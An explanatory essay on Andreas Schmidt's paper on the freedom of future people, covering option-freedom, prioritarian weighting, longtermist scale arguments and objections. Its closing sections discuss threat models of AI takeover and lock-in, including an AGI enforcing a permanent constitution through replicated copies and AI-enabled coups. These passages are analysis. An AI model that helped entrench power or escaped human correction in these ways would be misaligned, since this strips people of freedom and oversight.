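# Andreas Schmidt on the freedom of future people

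## What does Schmidt mean by the freedom of future people?

Liberal political philosophers hold that institutions should protect and extend people's freedom, but they have mostly had living people in mind. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Andreas T. Schmidt, Professor of Moral and Political Philosophy at the University of Groningen, asks what liberals should say once people who do not yet exist count as well. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, issued the paper as Working Paper No. 10-2023 in September 2023. According to PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published it in 2025 (volume 53, issue 2, pages 197–214).

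Schmidt argues that liberals who count the freedom of future people have liberal reasons to protect the future. He is replying to several authors who think liberalism gets in the way of what we owe to future people, because protecting the future means interfering with people's options today. Schmidt's objection is that they leave out future people's own freedom.

Schmidt calls his position long-term liberalism. It holds that freedom should be a central goal when people design institutions, make public policy and set social norms, and that in doing so they should often be particularly concerned with the ex ante effects on how freedom is distributed in the long-term future. Ex ante effects are the ones to expect given one's evidence, whether or not they occur. A government that stockpiles vaccine against a likely pandemic has acted well ex ante even if the pandemic never comes. Schmidt does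 not tie the phrase to expected value theory, which ranks actions by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes, and he allows other theories of decision. He refers to how freedom is distributed because he cares about who has it as well as how much of it there is. The word "often" allows for cases in which the near term comes first. Schmidt claims only to give an initial case for this view, and he keeps it generic on purpose so that people with different theories of the future can accept it.

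### Open and closed options

Schmidt uses "liberal" to mean someone who holds a liberal theory of what freedom is and gives freedom great weight in justifying institutions, policies and social practices, though other considerations can outweigh it. He sets aside public reason liberalism, which concerns how states should justify laws to citizens who disagree, and liberalism understood only as a commitment to certain institutions, such as individual rights and the rule of law.

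Schmidt uses a liberal theory of freedom called option-freedom, on which how free you are depends on which options are open to you and which are closed. Moralised theories, such as libertarian ones based on rights, fall outside it because they hold that an obstacle reduces your freedom only if it wrongs you, so a justly locked gate doesn't make you less free. Neo-republican theories also fall outside it, because they hold that you are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power over you, even if that person never uses it. But Schmidt points out that republicans often treat option-freedom as a necessary part of freedom, so his conclusions should matter to them too.

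People who accept option-freedom also disagree about what makes an option open. Some hold the interference view, on which I am free to do something if and only if no other person constrains me from doing it. Schmidt defends the Ability View, on which I am free to do something if and only if I am able to do it. The absence of constraint by others is then necessary but not enough. If a sick villager can't reach the nearest hospital because there is no road to it, the villager is still free to go on the interference view, since nobody is stopping them, but is not free to go on the Ability View.

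The villager's inability does not necessarily make them unfree. In *Abilities and the Sources of Unfreedom* (2016; abstract on PhilPeople), Schmidt distinguishes unfreedom from mere inability. Roughly, a constraint makes a person unfree only if someone else is morally responsible for it and it blocks an ability that the person would have in the best available distribution of abilities. Whether the villager is unfree therefore depends partly on whether someone else is morally responsible for the missing road.

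Schmidt says that most of the arguments for long-term liberalism would also work, with adjustments, on the interference view. "Most" seems right, because the two views treat some cases differently. If an asteroid ruins half the world's farmland, the survivors can do far less than before, but no person has constrained them. If researchers find a cure for a crippling disease, patients gain abilities although nobody had been obstructing them. Both are changes in freedom on the Ability View. On the interference view, they count only to the extent that other people's interference is involved, so someone who holds that view will see much less freedom at stake in future technology.

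### Counting and weighing options

Liberals want to know how free a person is overall, as well as whether they are free to do a particular act. Overall freedom comes in degrees and depends on all the options the person has. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed the simplest measure, which is to count the options, so a set of five offers more freedom than a set of four.

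Simply counting a person's options is a poor way to measure their freedom. If one person can choose among forty brands of toothpaste and another among four careers, the first comes out ten times as free. One remedy is to weight options by how good they are. If each toothpaste is worth 0.01 and each career 5 (invented figures), the first person's total is 0.4 and the second's is 20. Most theorists accept some adjustment of this sort, including Schmidt. He assumes that better options add more to overall freedom but doesn't say how to measure "better". He also leaves open whether variety counts in its own right, which theorists dispute.

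Another remedy is to deny that forty toothpastes count as forty options, but this requires a way to tell where one option stops and the next begins, a problem Schmidt does not claim to solve. In his example, two wine cellars give you more freedom than two bottles of wine, yet if you count each cellar and each bottle as one item, you get two in both cases. The philosopher Ian Carter proposes individuating freedoms by the regions of space and time that a person's body can occupy. Schmidt mentions this proposal without adopting it. He assumes that there is some way to individuate options consistently from one set to another, and he sets aside the deeper doubt about whether freedom can be measured at all.

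### Promoting freedom and respecting it

A liberal who can measure overall freedom can judge a policy by how it affects the distribution of that freedom among people. Philippe van Parijs, for instance, defends a universal basic income by arguing that it would distribute freedom better. For Schmidt, what makes one distribution better than another depends on why freedom matters.

Freedom has telic value when it is a good that it is fitting to promote, for example because it improves people's lives and helps societies progress. It has deontic value when it is owed to people as beings who set their own ends, and the fitting response is to respect it. The two can conflict. Suppose a state forces a gifted eighteen-year-old through medical school, and she then has more and better careers to choose from than she would have had otherwise. Her option-freedom over her life may well have increased, but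 the state has still failed to respect her.

Some philosophers think that deontic value needs a separate, moralised theory of freedom. Schmidt, mainly to save space, keeps one theory and tries to capture deontic value in how he ranks distributions. He says in a footnote that he is inclined to think telic value, properly spelled out, already covers whatever is plausible in deontic value. So he includes the deontic half of his framework partly for readers who disagree with him.

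For telic value he assumes prioritarianism, which ranks outcomes by a sum in which gains count for more when they go to people who have less. You give each person a number for overall freedom, put it through a function that rises more and more slowly, and add the results. Schmidt does not choose a function. As an illustration, which is not his, take the square root, so that an outcome scores

√f₁ + √f₂ + … + √fₙ

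where f₁ is the first person's freedom, and so on for all n people. Someone who rises from 4 units to 9 adds 3 − 2 = 1 to the score. Someone who rises from 64 to 69 has gained the same five units but adds only about 8.31 − 8 = 0.31. The gain to the less free person counts for roughly three times as much. Even so, four people at the higher level, each gaining five units, would outweigh that one person, by 1.23 to 1. Priority to the worse off slows the pull of large numbers and does not stop it, which matters in a theory about futures that may hold enormous numbers of people.

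Schmidt prefers this rule to simple addition because he thinks extra freedom probably does more good for those who have little. He also rejects the demand for the greatest *equal* freedom, which he associates with John Rawls and Herbert Spencer, among others. If two people have 9 and 64 units of freedom, cutting the second down to 9 would make them equal but nobody freer, and the prioritarian score would drop from 11 to 6. Another attraction of the rule is that the value of a gain depends only on how free the recipient already is, so we can judge a policy now without finding out how free medieval peasants were.

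The rule for deontic value is less simple. Schmidt follows the political philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti in holding that respect for persons, including future people, means guaranteeing each of them a certain measure of freedom, which he reads as a sufficiency level. He adds a duty to abstain from actions that foreseeably involve severe violations of freedom, or that would reduce people's freedom severely and without justification. This duty also applies above the sufficiency level. Suppose the level is 25 units (again an invented number). A policy that takes people from 69 units to 20 puts them below it, but a drop from 69 to 30 may also be wrong, even though it leaves them with enough. Schmidt's example is emitting greenhouse gases for minor benefits now when this causes large losses of freedom later. He says we owe these duties to persons, and where nobody can know who those persons will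 be, we can owe the duties to types of person, for example whoever lives on a particular stretch of coast in 2300.

What the duty requires depends heavily on what counts as "without justification". Schmidt gives a clear case but no general test, so two people could accept the duty and still disagree about almost any costly policy. He calls his stipulations "somewhat plausible" and says he makes them mainly to get the argument started. Two of them concern population ethics. He stipulates that we have telic reason to bring very free people into existence, and that respect gives us no such reason.

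### How much future, and how much weight

For the long-term half of long-term liberalism, Schmidt draws on *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023), by Schmidt and Barrett. It sets out institutional longtermism, the view that when choosing institutions we should often give significant weight to their expected long-term effects. Strong longtermists think improving the long-term future is the key priority and that near-term needs usually have to give way to it, while weak longtermists think it is one key priority among others and may not be the most important.

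People also differ over how far ahead to look. Long longtermism covers humanity's whole future, including effects a million or a billion years away. Medium longtermism covers only the next several hundred or several thousand years. One might stop there because the risk of human extinction is too high for longer horizons to make sense, or because the effects of what we do now fade by then.

| | Strong | Weak |
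|---|---|---|
| **Long** | *The* key priority, over all of humanity's future | *A* key priority, over all of humanity's future |
| **Medium** | *The* key priority, over hundreds to thousands of years | *A* key priority, over hundreds to thousands of years |

Schmidt considers his arguments compatible with all four combinations and the positions between them. He assumes weak longtermism and leaves open how far into the future it extends. Readers therefore don't need to believe that the year 1,000,000 matters more than next year, and those who think we can foresee nothing past the year 4000 can still accept much of his argument.

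### Who came before

Philosophers writing on future generations had mostly worked with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, or with republican and perfectionist ideas of freedom, and had said little about future people's options as such. One exception is Tonn (2009), who asks in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* how large a risk of extinction we may accept. From three obligations to future generations, one of which is to maintain their options, Tonn derives an acceptable risk of 10⁻²⁰ (one in a hundred billion billion) or less. Without taking up this number, Schmidt quotes Tonn for the simpler point that extinction is the worst case for future options because nobody is left to have any.

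The work closest to Schmidt's is Maria Paola Ferretti's *Present Risks, Future Lives: Social Freedom and Environmental Sustainability Policies*, published in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2023 while Schmidt was writing. Schmidt says that he reaches different conclusions, though he does not list them at that point. He also describes his project as wider. Ferretti bases the value of freedom on respect alone, while Schmidt appeals to a larger set of values. He also covers everything we owe to future people rather than only environmental duties, discusses how freedom should be distributed, and explicitly considers the far future. The two may also differ about what freedom is. *Dominating Risk Impositions*, an article on the ethics of risk, says that on Ferretti's earlier account freedom is the absence of external impediments to options, and its extent depends on how many different options a person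 has. Schmidt also requires that the person be able to take up those options.

The earliest academic source Schmidt could find is a 1998 chapter by Alessandro Vercelli, who argued that sustainable development should preserve the diversity of future option sets. Vercelli, and later Ferretti, connected this with a worry about paternalism. If we leave later generations a wide range of options, we do not have to decide for them what they ought to want.

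### Can anyone compare option sets across centuries?

The idea is attractive, but it assumes that we can tell how wide the range of options is. A clerk in 1723, asked to list the options open to a clerk today, would have missed video calls and antibiotics because the concepts did not exist. We would have the same problem listing the options open to people in 2323. Schmidt's assumption that options can be individuated consistently has to hold even when we compare today's options with future ones that we mostly cannot describe.

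Mistakes here would change the results. If the person in the earlier example who rises from 64 units to 69 lives in the future, and a finer vocabulary splits each of their options into ten, the rise becomes one from 640 to 690. Under the square-root rule, it then adds 0.97 instead of 0.31. That is nearly as much as the gain of the person who started with 4, even though nothing in the future person's life is different.

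Carter's regions of space and time would block this trick, since a cubic metre is the same size in every century. But the version that Schmidt reports counts where a person's body can be, and someone at a desk takes up the same space whether the screen shows a tax form or a live lecture from Nairobi. It would therefore barely count much of what computers have added to people's options. Regions also leave out the quality of options, which may be harder to measure. Schmidt expects future people to want very different lives from ours and takes this as a reason to keep them free. It is equally a reason to distrust our scoring of their options. We do not have their standards, and if we use our own, we bring back the paternalism that Vercelli hoped to avoid.

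The assumption is more defensible than this suggests, because we can make many comparisons without listing every option. If one set contains everything in another and more, it is larger on any sensible measure, whatever the additional options are. For example, if a regime in 2323 forbade its subjects to emigrate, publish or change their religion, they would have fewer options than they would without it, whatever technology existed by then. (The rulers might gain options, but prioritarian weights reduce the value of those gains if the rulers were already the freest people.) Extinction is even easier to compare. Long life, good health and free time also give rough evidence of freedom, since they tend to widen a person's options whatever those options are.

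This way of comparing fails when neither set contains the other. People in 2323 might travel between planets but have no privacy at all, and we would need a common scale to tell whether they are freer than we are. Trade-offs between generations often need such a scale, because the prioritarian weight on a future person's gain depends on how free that person already is. On the square-root figures, mistaking someone at 64 units for someone at 4 would make a five-unit gain seem about three times as valuable as it is.

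## Why should people who value freedom care about the far future?

Schmidt values options partly because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. This is a reason to want people in 2323 to have many options, even though we cannot list them. He borrows the idea from Ian Carter, who says that a thing has non-specific instrumental value if it is a means to some other good, whatever its particular instances are. Carter's example is money. You may want it for a bar of chocolate or a Mozart recording, but you also want it for whatever you turn out to desire later, so a lifetime's supply of chocolate is a poor substitute for a salary. Freedom can have the same kind of value, which means that people have reason to want options as such even if freedom is only ever a means to other things.

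### Options you may never use

People change, and psychologists have found that they underestimate how much they will. Someone who closes off every career but one at twenty is betting that they will still want it at fifty. Options also let people explore before they commit, which computer scientists call exploring before exploiting. John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" show people what is available, and trying out a way of life can also change what they want from one.

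Schmidt adds reasons based on agency. The philosopher Tom Hurka argues that agents must be able to reject options, which a person with only one option cannot do. Psychologists have argued that people without choices can develop learned helplessness and lose their sense of control over their lives. T. M. Scanlon holds that people usually need some choice to express their individuality. These points support having some options, but it is less clear that they support having ever more. Someone with twelve careers to choose from can already reject eleven, and a thirteenth would hardly make them more of an agent. The reasons based on changing tastes and exploration have no such obvious limit.

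Freedom also benefits whole societies. People differ in their tastes and ideas of a good life, so a society that leaves them free will suit more of them. They can learn from each other's experiments, including ones they would never try themselves. Reasonable people also disagree about what is good, so any of us might be wrong, and that is some reason not to force one conception of the good on everyone. Schmidt also thinks that respectful relations require people to respect each other's choices at least sometimes, which is possible only if people have choices to make.

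All this should also hold for people born in 2323, unless they turn out very different from everyone so far. They will change their minds and need to explore before they settle. Schmidt points out that you can accept this and still reject longtermism completely.

He also thinks that some of the reasons grow stronger over longer periods. Suppose, with invented figures, that each social experiment uses up 10 units of some benefit, that one in a hundred succeeds, and that a success gives the people who copy it 20 units a year in total. A hundred experiments use up 1,000 units, which the one success takes fifty years to replace. Over twenty years the experiments are a net loss, but over two centuries they produce four times what they used. The argument from diversity also grows stronger. Societies have changed much faster in the last two hundred years than before, and if this continues even a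 little, future people will probably want lives very unlike ours. We would then be bad at guessing which particular options to leave them, so it would be safer to leave them many.

Other reasons to value people's freedom don't get stronger the further in the future those people live. A person in the year 3000 will need to be able to reject options just as much as you do. It's also harder to know how to help people in the distant future, so we may have a stronger reason to want them to be free but be less able to make them free.

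### The Scale Argument

Future freedom matters for those reasons, but according to long-term liberalism, we should also often be particularly concerned with it. Schmidt's main argument for this, the Scale Argument, is that the expected number of future people is vast, so if an action has a significant expected effect on the long-term distribution of freedom, that effect will usually be vast.

The lowest estimate Schmidt cites is 10¹⁴ people, or 100 trillion. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) explain this figure in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They assume a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. Surviving for those ten million centuries would mean 10¹⁷ people, and a 0.1% chance of that gives an expected 10¹⁴.

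Here is an illustration, again with invented figures. A constitutional reform cuts the chance of a low-freedom future by 1 in 10,000, and each person in that future would have had 50 units less freedom than otherwise. The expected gain is

10¹⁴ × 1/10,000 × 50 = 5 × 10¹¹ units,

or about 62 units for each of the 8 billion people alive today. So a policy for the living could match the reform only by giving every one of them more extra freedom than separates the free future from the unfree one. (This is a plain sum. Schmidt's priority weights would change it, depending on how free everyone is to begin with.)

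The result depends heavily on the inputs. The sum assumes that the unfree future would last as long as humanity does. If it lasted only a thousand years, it would affect 10¹¹ people, and the gain per living person would fall to about 0.06 units. If the reform changed the odds by one in ten billion, the total gain would be 500,000 units, or less than a ten-thousandth of a unit per living person. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between such figures. The Scale Argument doesn't show that we have lasting influence over the future, only that such influence would matter enormously.

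Schmidt also cites estimates from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵, which involve artificial persons or space settlement. He doesn't discuss the freedom of artificial persons, and it is not obvious how to count it. Two copies of one digital mind, for example, might not have twice the freedom of a single copy, so the lower figure is safer here.

To explain how we might have lasting influence, Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind is blowing around a green. Most of the ball's movements don't last, but if it falls into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and a very durable bad society might be another. Schmidt therefore distinguishes two routes to a better long-term future.

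One reason is trajectory change. Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, and people who have to keep dealing with droughts and floods have fewer resources for anything else. A nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic might leave survivors who are too few, or too badly off, to recover for a very long time. Schmidt also lists misaligned AI and totalitarian lock-in.

The other route is to make humanity last longer, mainly by preventing extinction. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system could halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. If we expect 10¹⁴ future people, that reduction adds 50 million expected lives. Suppose each of those people would have 64 units of freedom, a figure I chose arbitrarily, as any figure would be. For each person alive today, the system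 would then cost $2.50 and add 0.4 expected units of freedom to the future.

### The Level Argument, and whether we already have too much choice

Schmidt's secondary argument is that if future people might be much freer than we are, we have a reason to steer towards such futures and to survive long enough to reach them. Incomes and abilities have grown enormously since industrialisation. Medicine and automation could free up more of people's lives, and norms about gender and family have only recently begun to loosen.

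Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, imagines someone in northern Europe in 1982 declaring that people had enough choice. Income per head was 40–45% lower than now, lives were shorter, and social norms were much less open to gay people. The claim looks wrong in hindsight, so we should be wary of making it about ourselves. Schmidt also cites a study that asked people at random moments whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if this had no bad consequences. They wanted to skip about 40% of their day, and 69% of their time at work, but thought that in a good life the figure would be at most 15%. Technology that closed this gap would give people hours a day to use as they liked.

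The best-known objection is that more choice makes people miserable. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argues in IAI's *Too much choice makes us less free* that too much choice soon leads to paralysis and anxiety. Choosing takes effort, you regret the options you turned down, and if things go badly you have only yourself to blame. Some philosophers hold a milder position that Schmidt calls the Sufficiency View, on which expanding choice matters only up to a level close to what well-off people in rich liberal countries have today. If they are right, the Level Argument fails, but the Scale Argument survives because a tyranny would still push people below that level.

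Schmidt replies that the evidence for choice overload is weak. A review of 50 studies found an average effect of almost zero; more choice helped in some and hurt in others. A later review found that the effect depends on conditions such as how hard the decision is and whether people already know what they want. Most of the studies also measure short-term reactions to shopping. Schwartz complains of spending a day choosing jeans, but once you have found a good pair, you can buy the same style for years. And when a particular option does harm, as cigarettes do, we can restrict it without cutting choice in general, just as we wouldn't cut everyone's income because some people spend it on cigarettes. Schmidt also cites a study of 56 countries which concluded that free choice has a large effect on happiness.

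This seems to me a good answer to Schwartz, but it gives the Level Argument less help than it might appear to.

The 56-country study measured how much choice people felt they had, not how many options they had. Schmidt also allows that extra choice might stop mattering at some extremely high level, and says his dispute with the Sufficiency View concerns present and near-future levels. The Level Argument is about people who may be far beyond those levels. If each doubling of freedom adds about the same amount of happiness, as each doubling of income seems to, then making people's freedom ten times greater adds a little over three times as much happiness as doubling it. That gain is well worth having, but it is small next to the numbers in the Scale Argument. Schmidt notes that priority weights may favour the global poor today over very free people later.

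### What do we lose if nobody is left?

Extinction is a strange case for a theory of freedom, because people who never exist are not unfree. Schmidt's telic argument relies on his stipulation that we have reason to bring very free people into existence. On that assumption, extinction would mean losing all the freedom those people would have had.

Respect gives a much weaker reason to prevent extinction. Suppose everyone freely decided to have no more children, and humanity ended peacefully around 2150. Nobody would have fallen below the sufficiency level, and no later people would exist to complain. Schmidt finds a respect-based reason to prevent extinction only where people would first have insufficient freedom, as starving survivors of a nuclear war would. He could have added that a sudden catastrophe takes every option from the people it kills, so anyone who causes it severely violates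 their freedom. But this reason would be almost as strong if a few thousand people survived and rebuilt civilisation, and it doesn't grow with the length of the future that extinction cuts off. For someone who cares only about respect, a long tyranny could easily be worse than extinction.

Much therefore depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Schmidt considers several views and finds that trajectory change does well on all of them. Totalism ranks outcomes by total freedom and averagism by average freedom, while perfectionism gives great weight to reaching very high levels of freedom. Wide person-affecting views compare how types of people fare, such as whoever is born in Lagos in 2400, and a freer trajectory also does better on at least some versions of these views.

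Totalists, averagists and perfectionists disagree more about extinction. Suppose 8 billion people have 40 units of freedom each and, if humanity survives, 80 billion more people will live later. Ignore everyone in the past. If the later people have 60 units each, the average rises to about 58, and both totalists and averagists will be glad that humanity survived. If they have 20 units each, the total still rises but the average falls to about 22, so averagists would prefer extinction. Perfectionists would want to know whether anyone reaches a very high level of freedom. Greaves and colleagues observe that people who care about improving lives, but not about creating good ones, may not think extinction is so bad.

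For people unsure which view is right, Schmidt discusses totalism with a critical range. If the range is 20 to 40 units of freedom, for example, an extra person with 50 units makes the outcome better, one with 30 leaves it equally good, and one with 10 makes it worse. This avoids the conclusion that an enormous population of barely free people is better than a smaller and much freer one. It also makes the case for survival depend on how free people will be, since 10¹⁴ people at 15 units each would be far worse than nobody. Schmidt thinks that such a rule would support long-term liberalism, but that it would support preventing extinction only given some optimism about the future. Choosing the range is also difficult. Most measures of freedom have no negative values, so we can't tell from the scale how little freedom is too little.

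### A guide for policy

Schmidt can leave some of this open because he considers only freedom's instrumental value. He separates which outcomes are ultimately better from which ranking would be a good guide for institutions and policy. If freedom is valuable only as a means, there is no need for an ultimate ranking of outcomes by freedom, and the sums above are part of the ranking used to guide institutions and policy.

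In the Scale Argument, we therefore shouldn't count the 5 × 10¹¹ units of freedom on top of whatever wellbeing they lead to. Similarly, a treasury may use national income as a guide to how well people are doing, but it shouldn't add income to wellbeing to calculate the total good. Freedom also can't explain by itself why extinction is bad. If freedom is a means to good lives, then creating free people is good only if creating people with good lives is good, and population ethicists disagree about whether it is.

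Freedom is a sensible guide for the far future because we know so little about what people will want then. Schmidt adds that most of freedom's value is probably instrumental, even if it also has intrinsic value. Many arguments for its intrinsic value are based on its being one part of something else, such as autonomy, but a society could have a lot of freedom and little autonomy if the other parts were missing.

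### Can small claims add up?

The Scale Argument adds together tiny improvements in the prospects of a great many people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, grants that such sums may favour the far future, but denies that this settles what we ought to do. In one of her cases, a bystander can either stop a driverless train, making its passengers late, or let it run over an unconscious man. The bystander should stop the train however many passengers there are, because their inconvenience doesn't add up to a claim that can compete with his life.

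Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* develops the point through contractualism, the theory that an act is right if it is permitted by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them together. Curran writes about wellbeing, but the argument carries over to freedom. The constitutional reform gives each future person a 1 in 10,000 chance of 50 units, or 0.005 units in expectation. A wrongly convicted prisoner we could release today would gain 50 units for certain. Her claim is 10,000 times as strong as any one of theirs, however many of them there are.

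One might assess people's complaints by outcomes instead of prospects. If 100 million people each run an independent 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, a pill that removes the risk will save about 5,000 of them, who each have a great deal at stake. Curran replies that catastrophes are different because they strike everyone or no one. Preventing one offers a very small chance of saving all 100 million rather than a likely group of 5,000 to save, so she discounts each person's complaint by 99.995%. A low-freedom future would be similar, since its institutions would affect nearly everybody at once.

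In the respect-based half of the Scale Argument, Schmidt says that long-term violations of freedom may weigh more heavily because they affect so many more people. Contractualists reject adding up claims in this way, and their objection is strongest against this half. Schmidt mentions the objection in a footnote but doesn't answer it. The telic half is safer, because telic reasons are reasons to promote a good, and a good can be larger when more people share in it.

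Contractualists have a serious problem of their own, though, which Curran discusses. In one case, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and a government can either protect the city or pay for one man's life-saving treatment. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most people think the government should do it, but the reasoning above favours the man. Curran suggests that governments can justify a whole *programme* of disaster prevention, because over many disasters it will almost certainly save someone. She doubts that this reply works for the far future, because it would take too many interventions. If each measure independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a government would need about 23,000 of them for a 90% chance that at least one works.

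But those odds apply to measures with tiny effects. If some institutions make a large difference to whether people in 2323 are free, contractualists can support them too, and Curran accepts that some long-term actions pass her test. The train case is also an imperfect match, because being late is a small harm, whereas living under a tyranny is a terrible but unlikely one. The volcano case suggests that we shouldn't treat the two alike.

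### Do distant people count equally now?

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that we have duties to people in the far future, although they are not yet our moral equals. He calls them "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. He argues that we can wrong them now, even if somebody repairs the damage before it reaches them. But expected personhood matters only because actual personhood does, so Floris infers that it gives a lower moral status. This inequality is temporary, because future people will have the same status we have today once they exist.

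In Floris's example, we can spend resources either on preventing severe climate harm in two thousand years or on trivial benefits for ourselves. The distant people's claims take priority because they have much more at stake. If the alternative is feeding people who are hungry now, and the interests are equally weighty, the living take priority. Floris concludes that the long-term future can be *a* key moral priority but not *the* key priority, which fits the weak longtermism Schmidt assumes. Floris's account could also help Schmidt, since it explains how reckless emissions wrong future people at the time of emission.

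The effect of unequal status on the Scale Argument depends on how unequal the statuses are, and Floris gives no figure. If a distant person's freedom counted for a tenth as much as ours, the 62 units in the illustration would become about 6, and if it counted for a hundredth, 0.6. His examples compare how much is at stake for each side but leave out the number of people, so we can't tell from them whether a large enough future population could outweigh the living.

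The inference itself is also questionable. Floris compares expected personhood to an opportunity to educate people, which is less valuable than actually educating them. But an opportunity is worth less partly because it may come to nothing, and the figure of 10¹⁴ already allows for the chance that future people never exist. Discounting again for that chance would count the same uncertainty twice. If the lower status has nothing to do with uncertainty, it applies even to someone who is almost certain to be alive in 2400. By Floris's own account, that person will be our full moral equal by the time a tyranny we failed to prevent takes away their freedom, and it is hard to see why their claim against us should be weaker until then.

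## Why should longtermists value freedom, and what follows for lock-in and AI?

Schmidt argues that longtermists have reason to promote future people's freedom even if they only want those people to be happy or devout. They know too little to settle now how people in 2400 will live. Long-term effects are very hard to predict, and we are also unsure what is good, so a plan could work exactly as intended and still produce a bad world. Researchers are building formal models for deciding under both kinds of uncertainty. Schmidt adds some rules of thumb: prefer actions that are robustly valuable, keep options open and avoid what is hard to reverse, and leave future people better able to act well. He thinks promoting freedom typically does well on all of them.

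An action is robust if it is valuable in many plausible futures and on many credible moral views. Schmidt grants that fundamentalist Christian theocracy has a small chance of being the best political system, but it is a much bigger moral gamble than liberal democracy because it is far more wrong on many credible views. Freedom is a safer bet because people with very different ethics have reason to want it, and because options stay useful when desires change. Robustness supports freedom only as a default, however, and Schmidt mentions factory farming as one exception. If animals matter as much as some ethicists think, leaving farmers free to carry on could be a terrible mistake, and moral uncertainty might favour a ban.

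Schmidt values reversibility because future people will differ from us in ways we can't foresee, and because some paths are good only if a particular prediction comes true. If it doesn't, people need to be able to leave the path. They will probably have more data and computing power than we do, and they will be there to see which solutions work. Schmidt therefore proposes a "temporal subsidiarity principle". Subsidiarity in politics means leaving a decision to the most local authority that can handle it. Applied to time, it means leaving the problems of 2400 to people in 2400, with enough room to solve them. Free debate may also improve people's moral views, so we shouldn't lock in contested values that may later turn out to be mistaken.

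Subsidiarity only helps with decisions that can wait. People in 2400 can't decide how much carbon dioxide we emit or whether we build a dangerous machine. The most we can do is make those decisions in ways that leave them options.

We can also empower future people by passing on knowledge, capital and working institutions. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that we can predict enough to design ideal institutions and work towards them. They suggest making institutions better at improving themselves through experiment and learning, which is easier where people can speak freely and try things. But empowerment can conflict with reversibility. The biology that lets people in 2400 cure a disease may also let them make one that kills everybody. Schmidt says greater capabilities will typically lead to better outcomes, but this depends heavily on his condition that future people are in a better position to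 choose wisely.

These rules also affect how to pursue a narrow goal. Other things equal, Schmidt would choose energy policies that don't strengthen authoritarian governments, and pandemic rules that are less likely to weaken liberal rights.

### Deciding for people who aren't here yet

Some philosophers think we owe it to future people not to run their lives, even if we would run them well. Andreas Bengtson, in *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People* (2019), argues that we can treat future people paternalistically if three conditions hold. Our choice must not prevent the person from coming into existence, she must be able to make the choice herself without significant disadvantage, and there must be no significant uncertainty now about her preferences. If we banned people in 2300 from living on Mars for the sake of their health, we would meet the second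 condition, because they could easily make that decision themselves. Cutting our emissions does not meet it, because future people can't go back and cut them for us.

The condition about preferences is hard to combine with Schmidt's argument. He wants to leave future people free largely because we don't know what they will want, but on Bengtson's account the same ignorance means we aren't being paternalistic. The charge of paternalism is therefore strongest for the next few generations, and for preferences we can be confident people will still have in 2300, such as not wanting to be locked up.

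Axel Gosseries and Jonathan Hoffmann argue for a duty to respect the sovereignty of future generations. Schmidt says only that long-term liberalism partly captures their concerns, since their frameworks differ from his and from each other's. He is right to say "partly", because sovereignty belongs to a generation as a group while option-freedom belongs to individuals, and people can have plenty of one and little of the other.

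### Lock-in

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defines a "value lock-in" as an event that makes one value system, or one set of value systems, persist for an extremely long time. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review of his 2022 book, his examples include a world government and a dominant AI carrying out fixed rules. He also worries about space settlement, because the first settlers' norms and laws could determine who gets access to other planets. He prefers a "morally exploratory" world with free speech and fairly free migration.

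MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He uses a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and are much less uncertain afterwards. A feature can therefore be locked in even if someone could still change it. For example, rulers have locked in their rule if they could give up power but almost certainly won't.

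Schmidt and Barrett report the economist Bryan Caplan's worry about totalitarian lock-in, in which surveillance and life extension might let dictators hold power for a very long time. Surveillance would stop their subjects from organising, and life extension would stop them from simply waiting for the dictator to die. Caplan also thinks that centralising political power globally makes this outcome more likely. This complicates one of Schmidt's examples of a robust action, global cooperation. A treaty that countries can leave is reversible, but a world government may not be, and it would leave dissidents with nowhere to go.

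Schmidt devotes only one paragraph to the dangers of AI and mentions AI in a few sentences elsewhere. He names three problems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across domains. The alignment problem is that its goals might differ from ours, or from the ones we ought to have. The control problem is that it might gain sweeping power over people. The entrenchment problem is that, even without a rogue AI, an authoritarian government could use AI to make its rule and its values much harder to dislodge. He also thinks that AI, if people develop and use it well, could vastly increase freedom, and not only by automating unwanted work. So he expects possible futures to range from very low to very high levels of freedom.

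Schmidt doesn't discuss how the three problems interact. Progress on alignment could make entrenchment easier, because an AGI that reliably does what its owner wants could help a dictator stay in power.

### What AGI could hold in place

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and have military and police AIs obey that AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the power would reload the original to check that they had kept their goals. Citizens would then be unable to amend the constitution or overthrow its guardians and, if the power were global, unable to move away. Even the founders could not change their minds, unless they had written in a way to do so. Other losses would depend on the constitution's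 terms, and a generous one might leave daily life almost unchanged.

In a separate Forethought paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have so far needed soldiers to carry them out and officials to keep the government running afterwards, and either can refuse. If machines do both jobs, soldiers and officials can no longer protect everyone else by refusing.

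MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close AI imitation of himself, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, the regime might never end, and nobody else could ever hold office.

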